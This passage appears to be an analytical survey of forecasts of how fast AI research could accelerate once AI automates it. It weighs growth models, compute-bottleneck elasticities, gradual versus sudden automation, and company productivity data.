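Davidson and Houlden's growth formula gives similar figures. With α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, AutomatedCorp is about 23 times as fast as NormalCorp (50^0.5 × 50^0.3), before any gain from better researchers. AutomatedCorp also uses a fifth of its chips to run its researchers, which lowers the figure to about 20. NormalCorp is about 11 times as fast as SlowCorp (50^0.5 × 5^0.3), before counting SlowCorp's less able staff.

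Greenblatt's estimate is therefore higher than the formula's 15 mainly because AutomatedCorp's copies and speed multiply its labour by 2,500 instead of 900. But the match does not confirm the symmetry, because the formula assumes that extra labour keeps helping at the same rate no matter how much a company already has.

Greenblatt also allows that the first AI able to automate research may need so much compute to run that the company starts with fewer and slower copies. AutomatedCorp would then describe the company at a later point, when the AI needs less compute. The speedup would start below 20 and reach that level through improvements made after full automation.

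### Whether losing labour is a guide to gaining it

In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader argued that the comparison makes SlowCorp look worse than it should. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and its researchers would have no good way to use that many with today's methods. They couldn't finish an ordinary large training run, which takes longer than a week. But companies developed their methods for the present ratio of labour to compute. If that ratio had always been like SlowCorp's, they would have learned to finish training runs within a day and to automate much of the routine testing that people now do. The reader still expected SlowCorp to be slower than NormalCorp, but couldn't guess by how much.

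AutomatedCorp wouldn't suffer as much from a sudden change in the ratio, because its researchers would have decades of thinking time to adapt. So part of SlowCorp's loss comes from the shock of the change, and AutomatedCorp would have no matching gain. The imaginary aliens avoid this problem, since they would have developed methods to suit slow researchers. But nobody knows how much slower than human companies the aliens would be, and Greenblatt's factor of 10 came from picturing SlowCorp in today's world.

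Greenblatt and Lifland had considered a related objection. A company that spends its money well will balance compute against staff, so a large cut to either might slow research more than an equally large increase would speed it up. Similarly, a wheat farmer would lose most of the crop with a hundredth of the usual water but gain little from a hundred times as much. They reply that the compute available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet appeared, and 2025, without either compute or labour becoming useless. Companies also can't buy much faster or much better people at any price, so they didn't choose today's level of human ability as the best balance. The reader who raised the problem of adaptation answered that this growth took years, which gave the field time to adjust.

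Another reader thought the history of compute was the wrong test because, in their view, progress depends on experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so the number of such experiments has changed far less. The authors found it implausible that researchers would learn so little about larger models from smaller experiments. They suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model, trained with about 10^25 operations, and run many experiments close to that size. The model would use about a thousand times less training compute, a loss they considered equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The reader accepted that this could work, but doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models, or taught AI to use tools, by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2.

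"Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation" concedes that some of the comparison is lopsided. Getting started and switching between tasks take up a larger share of a week than of a year, so the paper suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks if one seems unfair. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp mostly raises everyone else to their level. If a few exceptional people produce most of the important ideas, SlowCorp's loss would be larger than AutomatedCorp's gain. Both points make 20 look high, though neither suggests that the speedup would be small.

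One commenter accepted the argument but thought a speedup of 10 more likely than 20, because a thousand research groups might make the same 20 discoveries 50 times over. The authors replied that even with a harsh penalty for working in parallel (an exponent of 0.4), 50 times as many researchers would be worth as much as researchers about 5 times as fast. AutomatedCorp would still have its 50-fold advantage in speed. Using 0.4 for the duplication penalty in Davidson and Houlden's formula lowers AutomatedCorp's speedup from 23 to about 15.

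## The case that experiments cap the speedup

The estimates of 8 and 20 both assume that extra thinking always speeds up research, even if each addition helps less than the last. Sceptics doubt this because a researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works, and full automation adds no chips for such tests. Careful planning makes some experiments unnecessary. But the sceptics argue that once every experiment is planned as well as it can be, more AI researchers would only lengthen the queue for chips, so the speedup has a ceiling. Most of the five researchers Forethought interviewed also expected experiments to be the main limit.

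### The argument from other industries

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett would consider a software intelligence explosion about as likely as not if research needed only researchers' effort. They find it more plausible that research also needs data from experiments, and that neither can fully replace the other. Any acceleration would then last only until the company needed more chips.

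They point out that, of the software fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but they admit it doesn't show how well thinking could replace experiments. They also note that programming libraries, AI coding tools and laboratory equipment have already automated much of the work in research without a dramatic speedup. That observation dates from early 2025, when AI did far less research than it does now, and it concerns partial automation, where people still have to do the remaining tasks.

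Erdil and Barnett compare AI research mainly with manufacturing, using a measure called the elasticity of substitution, or σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of machines, companies use about σ% more machines per worker. When σ is above 1, economists call the two inputs substitutes, because plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that σ is 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett argue that a value this low in AI research would end an explosion before software became ten times as efficient, but they say they know of no good estimate for AI research itself.

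### How low the ceiling could be

Davidson and Houlden's model sets σ to exactly 1, a case that economists call Cobb-Douglas, which has no ceiling. A more general formula allows other values:

R = [αL^ρ + (1−α)C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

R is research input, L is labour and C is compute for experiments, each relative to its level before full automation. The weight on labour is α. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with compute fixed, research input can never exceed (1−α)^(1/ρ).

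Davidson applied this formula to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with equal weights on labour and compute. If ρ is −0.2 and labour grows 900-fold, the labour term falls from 1 to 900^−0.2, or about 0.26, while the compute term stays at 1. Their average is 0.63, and raising that to the power of −5 gives a research input of about 10. With unlimited labour, the average would be 0.5, which limits research input to 32.

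| ρ | σ | Research input with 900 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

The manufacturing estimate corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a limit between 5 and 6. According to Davidson, estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies limits of about 2 to 100.

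These figures leave out the duplication penalty (λ). If it applies to the whole research input, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, multiplying labour by 900 speeds up software progress 7.7 times when ρ is 0, 4 times when ρ is −0.2 and 2.2 times when ρ is −0.5. The limit on the speedup from any amount of labour at a ρ of −0.2 also falls from 32 to 8, which is their median speedup.

The limit depends heavily on both ρ and the weight α, though Davidson treats α as less important. Ho and Whitfill guess that AI companies spend between 59% and 75% of their research money on compute and the rest on researchers. If companies spend efficiently, these shares match the weights in the formula, so α would be about a third. With ρ at −0.2, that lowers the limit from 32 to less than 8, and 900 times the labour raises research input about 4 times instead of 10. Even at a ρ of 0, where there is no limit,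 a smaller α would reduce the 15 from Davidson and Houlden's growth formula to about 6. It would also divide Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research by three, which puts them all below 1.

A low weight on compute can also allow a large speedup. In the Slack poll behind the *AI 2027* figure of 21, the typical respondent expected to keep 60% of their speed with a tenth of the compute, and to gain 18% with ten times as much. The formula reproduces both answers if ρ is about −0.6 and compute has a weight of only 12%. The limit on research input is then 38, despite the low ρ, and 900 times the labour gives an input of 30. This limit is likely to be too high for leading companies, which probably depend more on compute than the respondents did.

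A ceiling also slows progress after the first day, because it weakens the feedback. The returns parameter r equals λα/β, where α is the percentage by which research input rises when labour rises by 1%. Under Cobb-Douglas α is constant, but with a negative ρ it falls as labour becomes abundant. If ρ is −0.2, the jump to 900 times the labour cuts α from 0.5 to 0.2. That lowers r from Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 to about 0.5 before AI has made any improvements. The first doubling of software would take 23 days instead of 12, and the second would take about 9% longer than the first. With Davidson and Houlden's other median values, progress accelerates after full automation only if ρ is above about −0.05.

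### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research directly. They reasoned that a company trying to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and that σ can be inferred from the size of this response. They gathered 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and compared each company's research compute per employee with its wages relative to the cost of renting chips.

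Compute became much cheaper relative to labour over this period, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. Companies do this when two inputs are substitutes, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, with equal weights on labour and compute, 900 times as much labour would raise research input about 300-fold.

Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, in which research depends on the number of experiments run at close to the scale of the largest training runs. As models grew, the price of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, as expected if labour and experiments are complements. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour without extra experiments would add nothing to research output.

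The choice between the two versions also determines whether an explosion can continue. If σ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating as long as the duplication penalty λ is larger than β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. If they did, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

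The second estimate stayed close to zero or below it in every check they ran. The first was less stable, falling to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated the price of compute. They describe the 0.89 as qualitatively similar, although it is below 1 rather than above it. With a standard error of 0.10, it is compatible with Cobb-Douglas or with mild complementarity. Taken at face value, it implies a ρ of −0.12 and a limit above 300, and multiplying labour by 900 would multiply research input by about 15.

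The data are weak, particularly for the second version. Whitfill and Wu had no records of how much compute each company used for research. They took the ratio from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also makes their figure for research compute always a third of their figure for training compute. The second version includes training compute among its explanatory variables, so it unsurprisingly accounts for 98% of the variation.

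The ratio is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10%. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The evidence had not improved much by late 2026. In September, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings inconclusive and cited no newer estimate. Chan and colleagues also described the evidence on compute as mixed. Tadepalli published a model in October but left experiments to future research.

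### Whether small experiments are enough

The two estimates differ so much because they make opposite assumptions about whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. If researchers can, cheaper compute buys more useful experiments. If they instead need experiments that grow in step with the largest training runs, cheaper compute may buy no more of them than before. Chan and colleagues say that in this second case, the limited data suggest a software intelligence explosion is impossible. Whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones is also a crux for Josephson in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*

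Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve these predictions. But some of the best ideas look unimpressive at small scale. The transformer, for example, brings much larger gains when training uses a lot of compute than when it uses little. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms made initial training 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. A company with a fixed stock of chips might therefore find fewer improvements with small experiments, and might gain less from those it found because its largest models had stopped growing.

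Whitfill and Wu represent this issue in their second version with a number, x, that multiplies the experiments a company can run. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the largest training run is just as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000. A constant x doesn't affect their estimate or whether an explosion occurs. But AI researchers might be better than people at learning from small experiments, which would raise x, with the same effect as giving the company more chips. If ρ is −0.5, multiplying labour by 900 raises research input by a factor of only 3.7. If each chip also yielded ten times as many useful experiments, research input would rise by a factor of 33.

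### Davidson's replies

Davidson calls the shortage of compute the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but argues that figures from other industries exaggerate it. One reply is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. Both labour and experiments would then grow with software, and research input would double each time software doubled, whatever the value of ρ. With Davidson and Houlden's median values for λ and β, r would be 2.4. (That is probably too high, since experiments also became cheaper in the past, and β would need a new estimate that allowed for this.)

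This argument answers the claim that a fixed stock of chips must stop an explosion, but it doesn't support a large initial speedup. On the first day of full automation the software has not yet improved, so 900 times as much labour can run only as many experiments as before. The speedup would start low and grow as experiments needed less compute.

A sceptic can respond that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better software doesn't increase their number because the largest models grow too. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments has fallen over the past ten years. If they were essential, software progress should have slowed. A fall in experiments without a slowdown would be strong evidence against a σ near zero, because at that value extra researchers couldn't have made up for the lost experiments.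 But Davidson doesn't count the experiments, and the worldwide number could have fallen while the number at each leading company held steady.

Davidson also finds the ceilings implausible. With a ρ of −0.4, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress less than six times as fast. Davidson doubts any ceiling below 10 and is sceptical of one below 30, after discussing with AI researchers what abundant labour could do, such as stopping unpromising experiments early and optimising every part of the system. The estimates of 8 and 20 already rest on judgements of this kind, so Davidson's doubts add little new evidence.

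History is better evidence for the same conclusion. The formula treats labour and compute alike, so with equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, unlimited compute, like unlimited labour, couldn't have made research more than six times as fast. Yet companies still want more compute after the ten-million-fold growth that Greenblatt and Lifland cite. That demand is hard to reconcile with strong complementarity between labour and raw compute. It is easier to reconcile with a ceiling set by the number of near-frontier experiments, which didn't grow in the same way. History therefore counts against the comparison with manufacturing much more than against Whitfill and Wu's second version.

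Several other replies only make the ceiling less certain. Davidson notes that the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two in the data behind most estimates of ρ, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but the true ceiling could be lower or higher. Davidson also points out that these data compare more workers with fewer, and don't measure the effect of smarter or faster ones. Smarter researchers could get more from every experiment, but the 30 copies in Davidson and Houlden's definition have only average ability, and a copy that thinks 30 times as fast still has to wait for experimental results. Greater ability would therefore matter more later in the explosion than at its start.

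A further reply would remove the ceiling. Studies that cover longer periods find values of ρ closer to 0, and the economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because companies gradually invent methods to suit their new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could do this in days or weeks. They would need to find only one productive kind of research that uses little compute, such as better scaffolding or better data. In principle they could even replace all experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, though Davidson agrees that this is not feasible. The reply depends on how quickly the company can reorganise its research. New methods may need testing, and software progress would stay closer to the capped speed until the company had found them.

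Experiments that need less compute and new methods would still leave a limit on how much research can be done at once. Ho and Whitfill observe that in the standard growth model, enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, experiments take time, and some discoveries have to build on others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) therefore adds a parameter for the limits of parallel work. In a version that Ho and Whitfill credit to Phil Trammell, research input and the existing level of software are complements, so a sudden large increase in research input can't raise the level of software very far at once. This kind of limit could hold down the initial speedup even if chips were plentiful.

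Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. On this view, compute would make little difference while AI labour was 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution, but a large difference at 100,000 times. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite any bottlenecks, effective compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

That understates the effect on the starting speed. With equal weights, 1,000 times the labour gives a research input of 32 if ρ is 0 and about 10 if ρ is −0.2, and r has already fallen below 1 with Davidson and Houlden's median values. Davidson wrote in April 2025 that a ρ of 0 was probably a bit too high, but he and Houlden used it that August. Changing ρ to −0.1, the middle of Davidson's range, lowers the speedup in their simulation from 7.7 to 5.5.

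### How to measure the elasticity

Ho and Whitfill think researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of existing data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. They would also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising both labour and compute across teams, and suggest using AI agents in place of people to save money. It would be even cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

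The survey would be easy to run, but it could hardly detect a ceiling. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research input by 41% if ρ is 0, 40% if it is −0.2 and 37% if it is −0.5, and no manager can guess that precisely. With 100 times the labour, research input would be 10, 6 and 3.3 times as high, and an experiment could detect that difference. A company could run such an experiment by giving a team 100 times as many AI agents, though it couldn't do so with people.

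A useful experiment would therefore vary the number of agents at least a hundredfold, test each number with several compute budgets, and measure how much the resulting algorithms improve a much larger model. The last step would show whether small experiments had been enough. It would also be expensive, and Ho and Whitfill warn that few organisations have enough compute for tests at the scale of the largest models.

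Companies' spending could also help show whether σ is above or below 1. As AI makes research labour cheaper, the share of research spending that goes to labour, human and AI together, should rise if σ is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any company spends on running AI for research. They note, however, that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, so it apparently valued the extra labour more, though the share may have been tiny to begin with.

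## The case against starting the model at full automation

The estimated speedups of 8 and 20 compare research that AI does entirely with research that people do almost alone. No company will go from one to the other overnight. Slightly weaker AI will first do most of the research and find many of the easiest improvements. So progress on the first day of full automation could be much faster than in 2020 to 2024 but only a little faster than on the day before.

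Davidson and Houlden expect their main simulation to overestimate the explosion because it starts at full automation. If AI makes software progress 30 times as fast at that point, for example, earlier AI may already have made it 10 times as fast. Software would then be closer to its effective limit when the simulation starts.

### How much of the speedup earlier AI uses up

As a rough estimate from their growth equations, four doublings of software halve the pace of progress if research input stays the same and ideas get harder to find at their middle rate (β = 0.25). Software has recently doubled about four times a year, so its progress would have slowed by half each year if companies hadn't kept adding researchers and chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which is almost exactly enough to cancel the growing difficulty.

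Extra progress that comes from AI's help has no such compensation, because it makes the next improvements harder to find without adding staff or chips. Each year's worth of software progress that earlier AI brings forward therefore halves the speedup at full automation. The median of 8 is about half the growth formula's 15, so it allows for about one such year. If earlier AI doubled the recent pace for two years, it would bring forward two years' worth of progress, and the speedup would be about 4.

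The same reasoning applies to the example of 30 and 10. Suppose the weaker AI arrives eight months before full automation and gives the same amount of help throughout. Progress is at first 10 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, but the company uses up ideas so quickly that after eight months it is only 2.3 times as fast. Full automation then triples the pace, because the new AI is three times as useful. That makes progress about 7 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, instead of 30 times.

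The company still gets the improvements that earlier AI made, but it gets them before full automation, so a simulation that starts then leaves them out. The objection therefore lowers the estimated starting speed more than the estimated total progress across the whole period of automation.

### A boost that grows over five years

To test whether the sudden start affects their conclusions, Davidson and Houlden ran a version of the simulation in which AI's help builds up gradually. AI adds 10% to the usual pace of software progress at the beginning. The boost then grows for five years, which is how long they expect compute to keep growing quickly, until it reaches a maximum between 2 and 32. (They describe this growth as exponential in one place, but their equation makes it linear.)

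The gradual version starts before full automation, so they changed two other inputs. In the main simulation, they had lowered the returns parameter, r, from 1.7 to 1.2 to account for software progress before full automation. The gradual version already includes that progress, so they restored r to 1.7. They also added three orders of magnitude to the distance from the effective limit.

| | Sudden start | Gradual boost |
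|---|---|---|
| Returns parameter, r | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | 0.57 to 5.1, median 1.7 |
| Distance to the effective limit, in orders of magnitude | 6 to 16, median 11 | 9 to 19, median 14 |
| Chance of 3 years of AI progress within one year | 56% | 59% |
| Chance of 10 years of AI progress within one year | 17% | 32% |
| Chance of 10 years of AI progress within four months | 12% | 24% |

A change meant to answer the charge of exaggeration almost doubled the chance of a very large explosion. Davidson and Houlden presume that this is because the gradual version uses a higher r and a more distant limit. Those inputs favor a large explosion more than changing the starting date alone would require. In the gradual version, r has fallen from 1.7 to about 1.34 after the first 3 of the 14 orders of magnitude. The main simulation starts with the same 11 orders of magnitude left, but with an r of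 1.2.

A larger problem in the equations is that the rule for how long each doubling takes assumes AI does all the research, so that twice as much software means twice as much research labour. The gradual version applies this rule from the first day, when AI adds only 10% and people still do nearly everything. Better software should add very little labour at that stage. With the middle inputs and a maximum boost of 8, software progress peaks less than two years into the simulation, when the boost is only a little over 3, and most of the explosion is over years before the boost reaches its full size.

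The 32% is therefore poor evidence that gradual automation leads to a bigger explosion. The exercise also does not show that the objection is harmless, because the feedback is too strong during the period the objection concerns. Greenblatt separately argues that five years is unrealistically long and hides the one-time gain from automation. The AI Futures Project also criticises the variant's starting conditions. A better test would strengthen the feedback only as AI took over more of the research.

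### Comparing full automation with the AI of eight months before

Greenblatt keeps the sudden start but proposes a smaller jump, setting f to the speedup over the AI that existed eight months before full automation instead of the speedup over people alone. With Greenblatt's guesses for the other inputs, Davidson and Houlden's model then produces about 2.5 years of AI progress in the first year. Software progress would have to average about five times its recent pace to produce this on its own.

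Greenblatt describes this as an ad hoc correction and offers it while discussing what full automation would be worth even without a sustained acceleration. The growth equations partly support it. AI assistance that began long ago no longer speeds up progress much, because ideas have since become harder to find. Only recent gains in AI's usefulness still have their full effect, so it makes sense to compare full automation with AI from some months earlier.

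Eight months isn't long enough for the boost from earlier AI to disappear completely, though. In the example of 30 and 10, the correction is too severe. It would set f to 3, while the equations give about 7 because the earlier AI still more than doubles the pace. The correction would be too mild if earlier AI had been speeding up research for several years and had used up far more of the easy improvements.

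### Automating coding first, then research taste

Another way to avoid an arbitrary jump is to simulate the automation itself. In the AI Futures Project's model of December 2025, the successor to the *AI 2027* forecasts, the user does not choose an initial speedup. The model uses the AI's coding skill, its research taste and the company's compute for experiments to calculate how much AI speeds up software research at each moment. It covers the period from the present to superintelligence in three stages, using the same equations throughout.

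The first stage ends with an automated coder, which is an AI that can do the work of the company's entire coding staff using 5% of its compute. To estimate when this will happen, the forecasters extended a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, which the evaluation organisation METR measures. In the second stage, AI writes all the code while people still help choose and interpret the experiments. This stage lasts until AI has as much research taste as the company's best researcher. Its length depends on how much faster coding helps, how good AI's taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. In the third stage, AI no longer needs human researchers, and progress comes mainly from AI choosing better experiments than any person could.

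Improvements get harder to find throughout the simulation, so earlier AI uses up the easy ones before full automation. The *AI 2027* timelines forecast left this out. It also gave partly automated research too large a speedup, in part because of a programming error. With median inputs, the new model moved the arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. Reducing the effect of earlier AI accounted for about two of those five years.

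An explosion is also less likely in the new model. In the median case, if research taste were the only thing improving after full automation, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got shorter. Growing compute and better coding also speed up research, so the outcomes range from superintelligence within months to an explosion that fades until the company gets more chips.

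Greenblatt thinks the AI Futures Model somewhat underestimates the gain from full automation, because the number and speed of the AIs matter only for coding in the model. A thousand fast AI researchers with excellent taste could put years of thought into designing a single experiment, but the model leaves this out. Davidson and Houlden do nearly the opposite, counting extra copies and speed but no extra ability. A complete model would need both effects, and the true speedup at full automation is probably larger than the AI Futures Model implies.

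Lifland makes a similar adjustment by hand, raising the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of automated coding from the model's 43% to 60%. This was partly because a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments, and partly because AI might also automate the design and production of hardware. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on what happens after automated coding than on when automated coding arrives, and thinks arguments about how to model the later period matter more than better estimates of the inputs.

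The forecasters now expect automated coding earlier than they did. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They now define the milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

In a later update, the AI Futures Project gave most weight to a new measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimate was an uplift of 2 in mid-2026, with the part above 1 doubling every five months. Coding would be fully automated at an uplift of 20, about 21 months later. AI would already make programmers 7 times as fast eight months before full automation, and 12 times as fast four months before. The automated coder would therefore be less than three times as useful as the AI of eight months earlier,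 although it would be 20 times as useful as no AI. These figures cover only coding, but they show how much a correction like Greenblatt's depends on how many months separate the two AIs being compared.

### An explosion without full automation

Tadepalli's model has no day of full automation. People can do every research task, and AI can do a growing share of them that never reaches 100%. The number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed.

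AI progress feeds back into research in two ways. Greater capability lets AI do more of the tasks. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already do, which is like having a larger AI workforce. An explosion needs both, because with efficiency alone, AI would finish its tasks almost at once and then wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improved, a workforce of constant size would have to cover more and more tasks.

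The waiting sets a ceiling on how much research the company can do, even if AI labour is unlimited:

highest research capacity = L / h^(1/(1 − σ))

L is what the human researchers could produce alone, and h is the share of tasks that only people can do. The elasticity σ applies between research tasks, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, so a shortage on any task limits total research output. The ceiling is about 6 times L when people must do half the tasks, and about 370 times L when they must do a tenth. The last few tasks matter a great deal, but output doesn't jump on a particular date, because the ceiling rises steadily as people's share shrinks and the company approaches it only as its AI labour becomes cheaper.

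Each of the two conditions has a returns parameter similar to r, and both must be above 1 for an explosion:

- Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour per chip doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli's estimate is 1.07, based on efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold.
- Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The estimate is 3.45.

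No public list shows which research tasks AI can do, so the second estimate is indirect. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, and that research tasks have the same distribution of lengths as METR's 96 test tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to compute.

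Both estimates are above 1, but the inputs are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on the chosen ranges and the data come from a time when people did most of the research.

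The finding that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle is more robust. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. The rate of efficiency progress also accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

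This approach doesn't require an assumption about how much labour arrives at full automation, but it can't provide a value for f. Tadepalli notes that the model is unsuitable for studying what happens once AI can do everything. It leaves out experiments and counts AI with better taste than the best researchers only as more efficient labour. It is useful for judging whether progress would accelerate on the way to full automation. A company that reached full automation would no longer face the ceiling, and its speed would again depend on the size of its AI workforce and the supply of experiments.

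### Why more code doesn't mean equally fast research

If automation happens gradually, companies should be able to measure the speedup as it grows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code a day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written more than 80% of the code merged in May, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The report also describes a March poll of 130 employees on research teams, in which the median respondent estimated that a version called Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without AI.

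Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. One reason is that people now use Claude for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the job. Nobody had thought it worth that much time, so the company gained less from the fixes than the estimate suggests.

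Writing code is also only part of research. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, and employees have more new ideas than the company can pursue. Experiments still need chips. Under Davidson and Houlden's growth formula, even if all research labour had grown eightfold, not just code-writing, software progress would be only 1.9 times as fast if the increase came from more researchers, or 2.8 times if it came from faster ones. With a fourfold increase, it would be between 1.5 and 2 times as fast.

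AI's research taste has also improved, but remains further behind than its coding. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had pursued an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models beat the human choice only about 20% of the time. Taste's lag behind coding fits the AI Futures Model's assumption that companies will automate coding first.

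Chan and colleagues put the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads at 26% in August 2026. This share is a better guide than the amount of code because it covers the other parts of the job. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its model development work into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. If people still had to do the other 74%, then under Tadepalli's formula, research capacity could reach at most about 2.2 times what people could produce alone, however cheap AI became.

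These figures also provide a rough check on the capability estimate of 3.45. The share of work that AI didn't lead fell by a quarter in five months, from 99% in March to 74% in August. Tadepalli's estimate from task lengths implies a fall of about two thirds over the same period. Using the slower observed rate in the formula would reduce the capability returns to about 1. This evidence is too weak to reject the original estimate, because it covers a single period that began with almost no automation, and because leading work under human supervision is different from being able to do it alone. But it suggests capability could be as much of an obstacle as efficiency.

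### Whether AI research is already feeding on itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI already helps enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

One estimate of whether progress can sustain its own acceleration multiplies three quantities and checks whether the product is above 1. The first is the return to research, set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The second is how much a one-point gain in capability adds to research effort. The third is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, estimated at 6.5 from the relationship between compute and scores. For the product to be above 1, the second quantity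 has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. By this measure, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point by spreading the fourfold gain from Anthropic's poll over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. A gain of 15% per point over the same range would have made staff more than 9 times as productive.

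The 9% is probably too high. It relies on employees' own estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely exaggerated, and the poll was about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. The 9% also measures how much AI helps people with their tasks, while the 15% threshold applies to all research effort, including experiments. If labour and experiments have equal weight, as Davidson and Houlden assume, four times as much labour only doubles research effort, so the gain falls to about 4% per point.

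The gain per point could be higher now than its average over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, it would be 19% per point and above the threshold. Accounting for the need for experiments would bring it back to 9%. A company could settle much of this by giving similar teams the same number of chips and models a few points apart, then comparing how much each team improves the company's algorithms.

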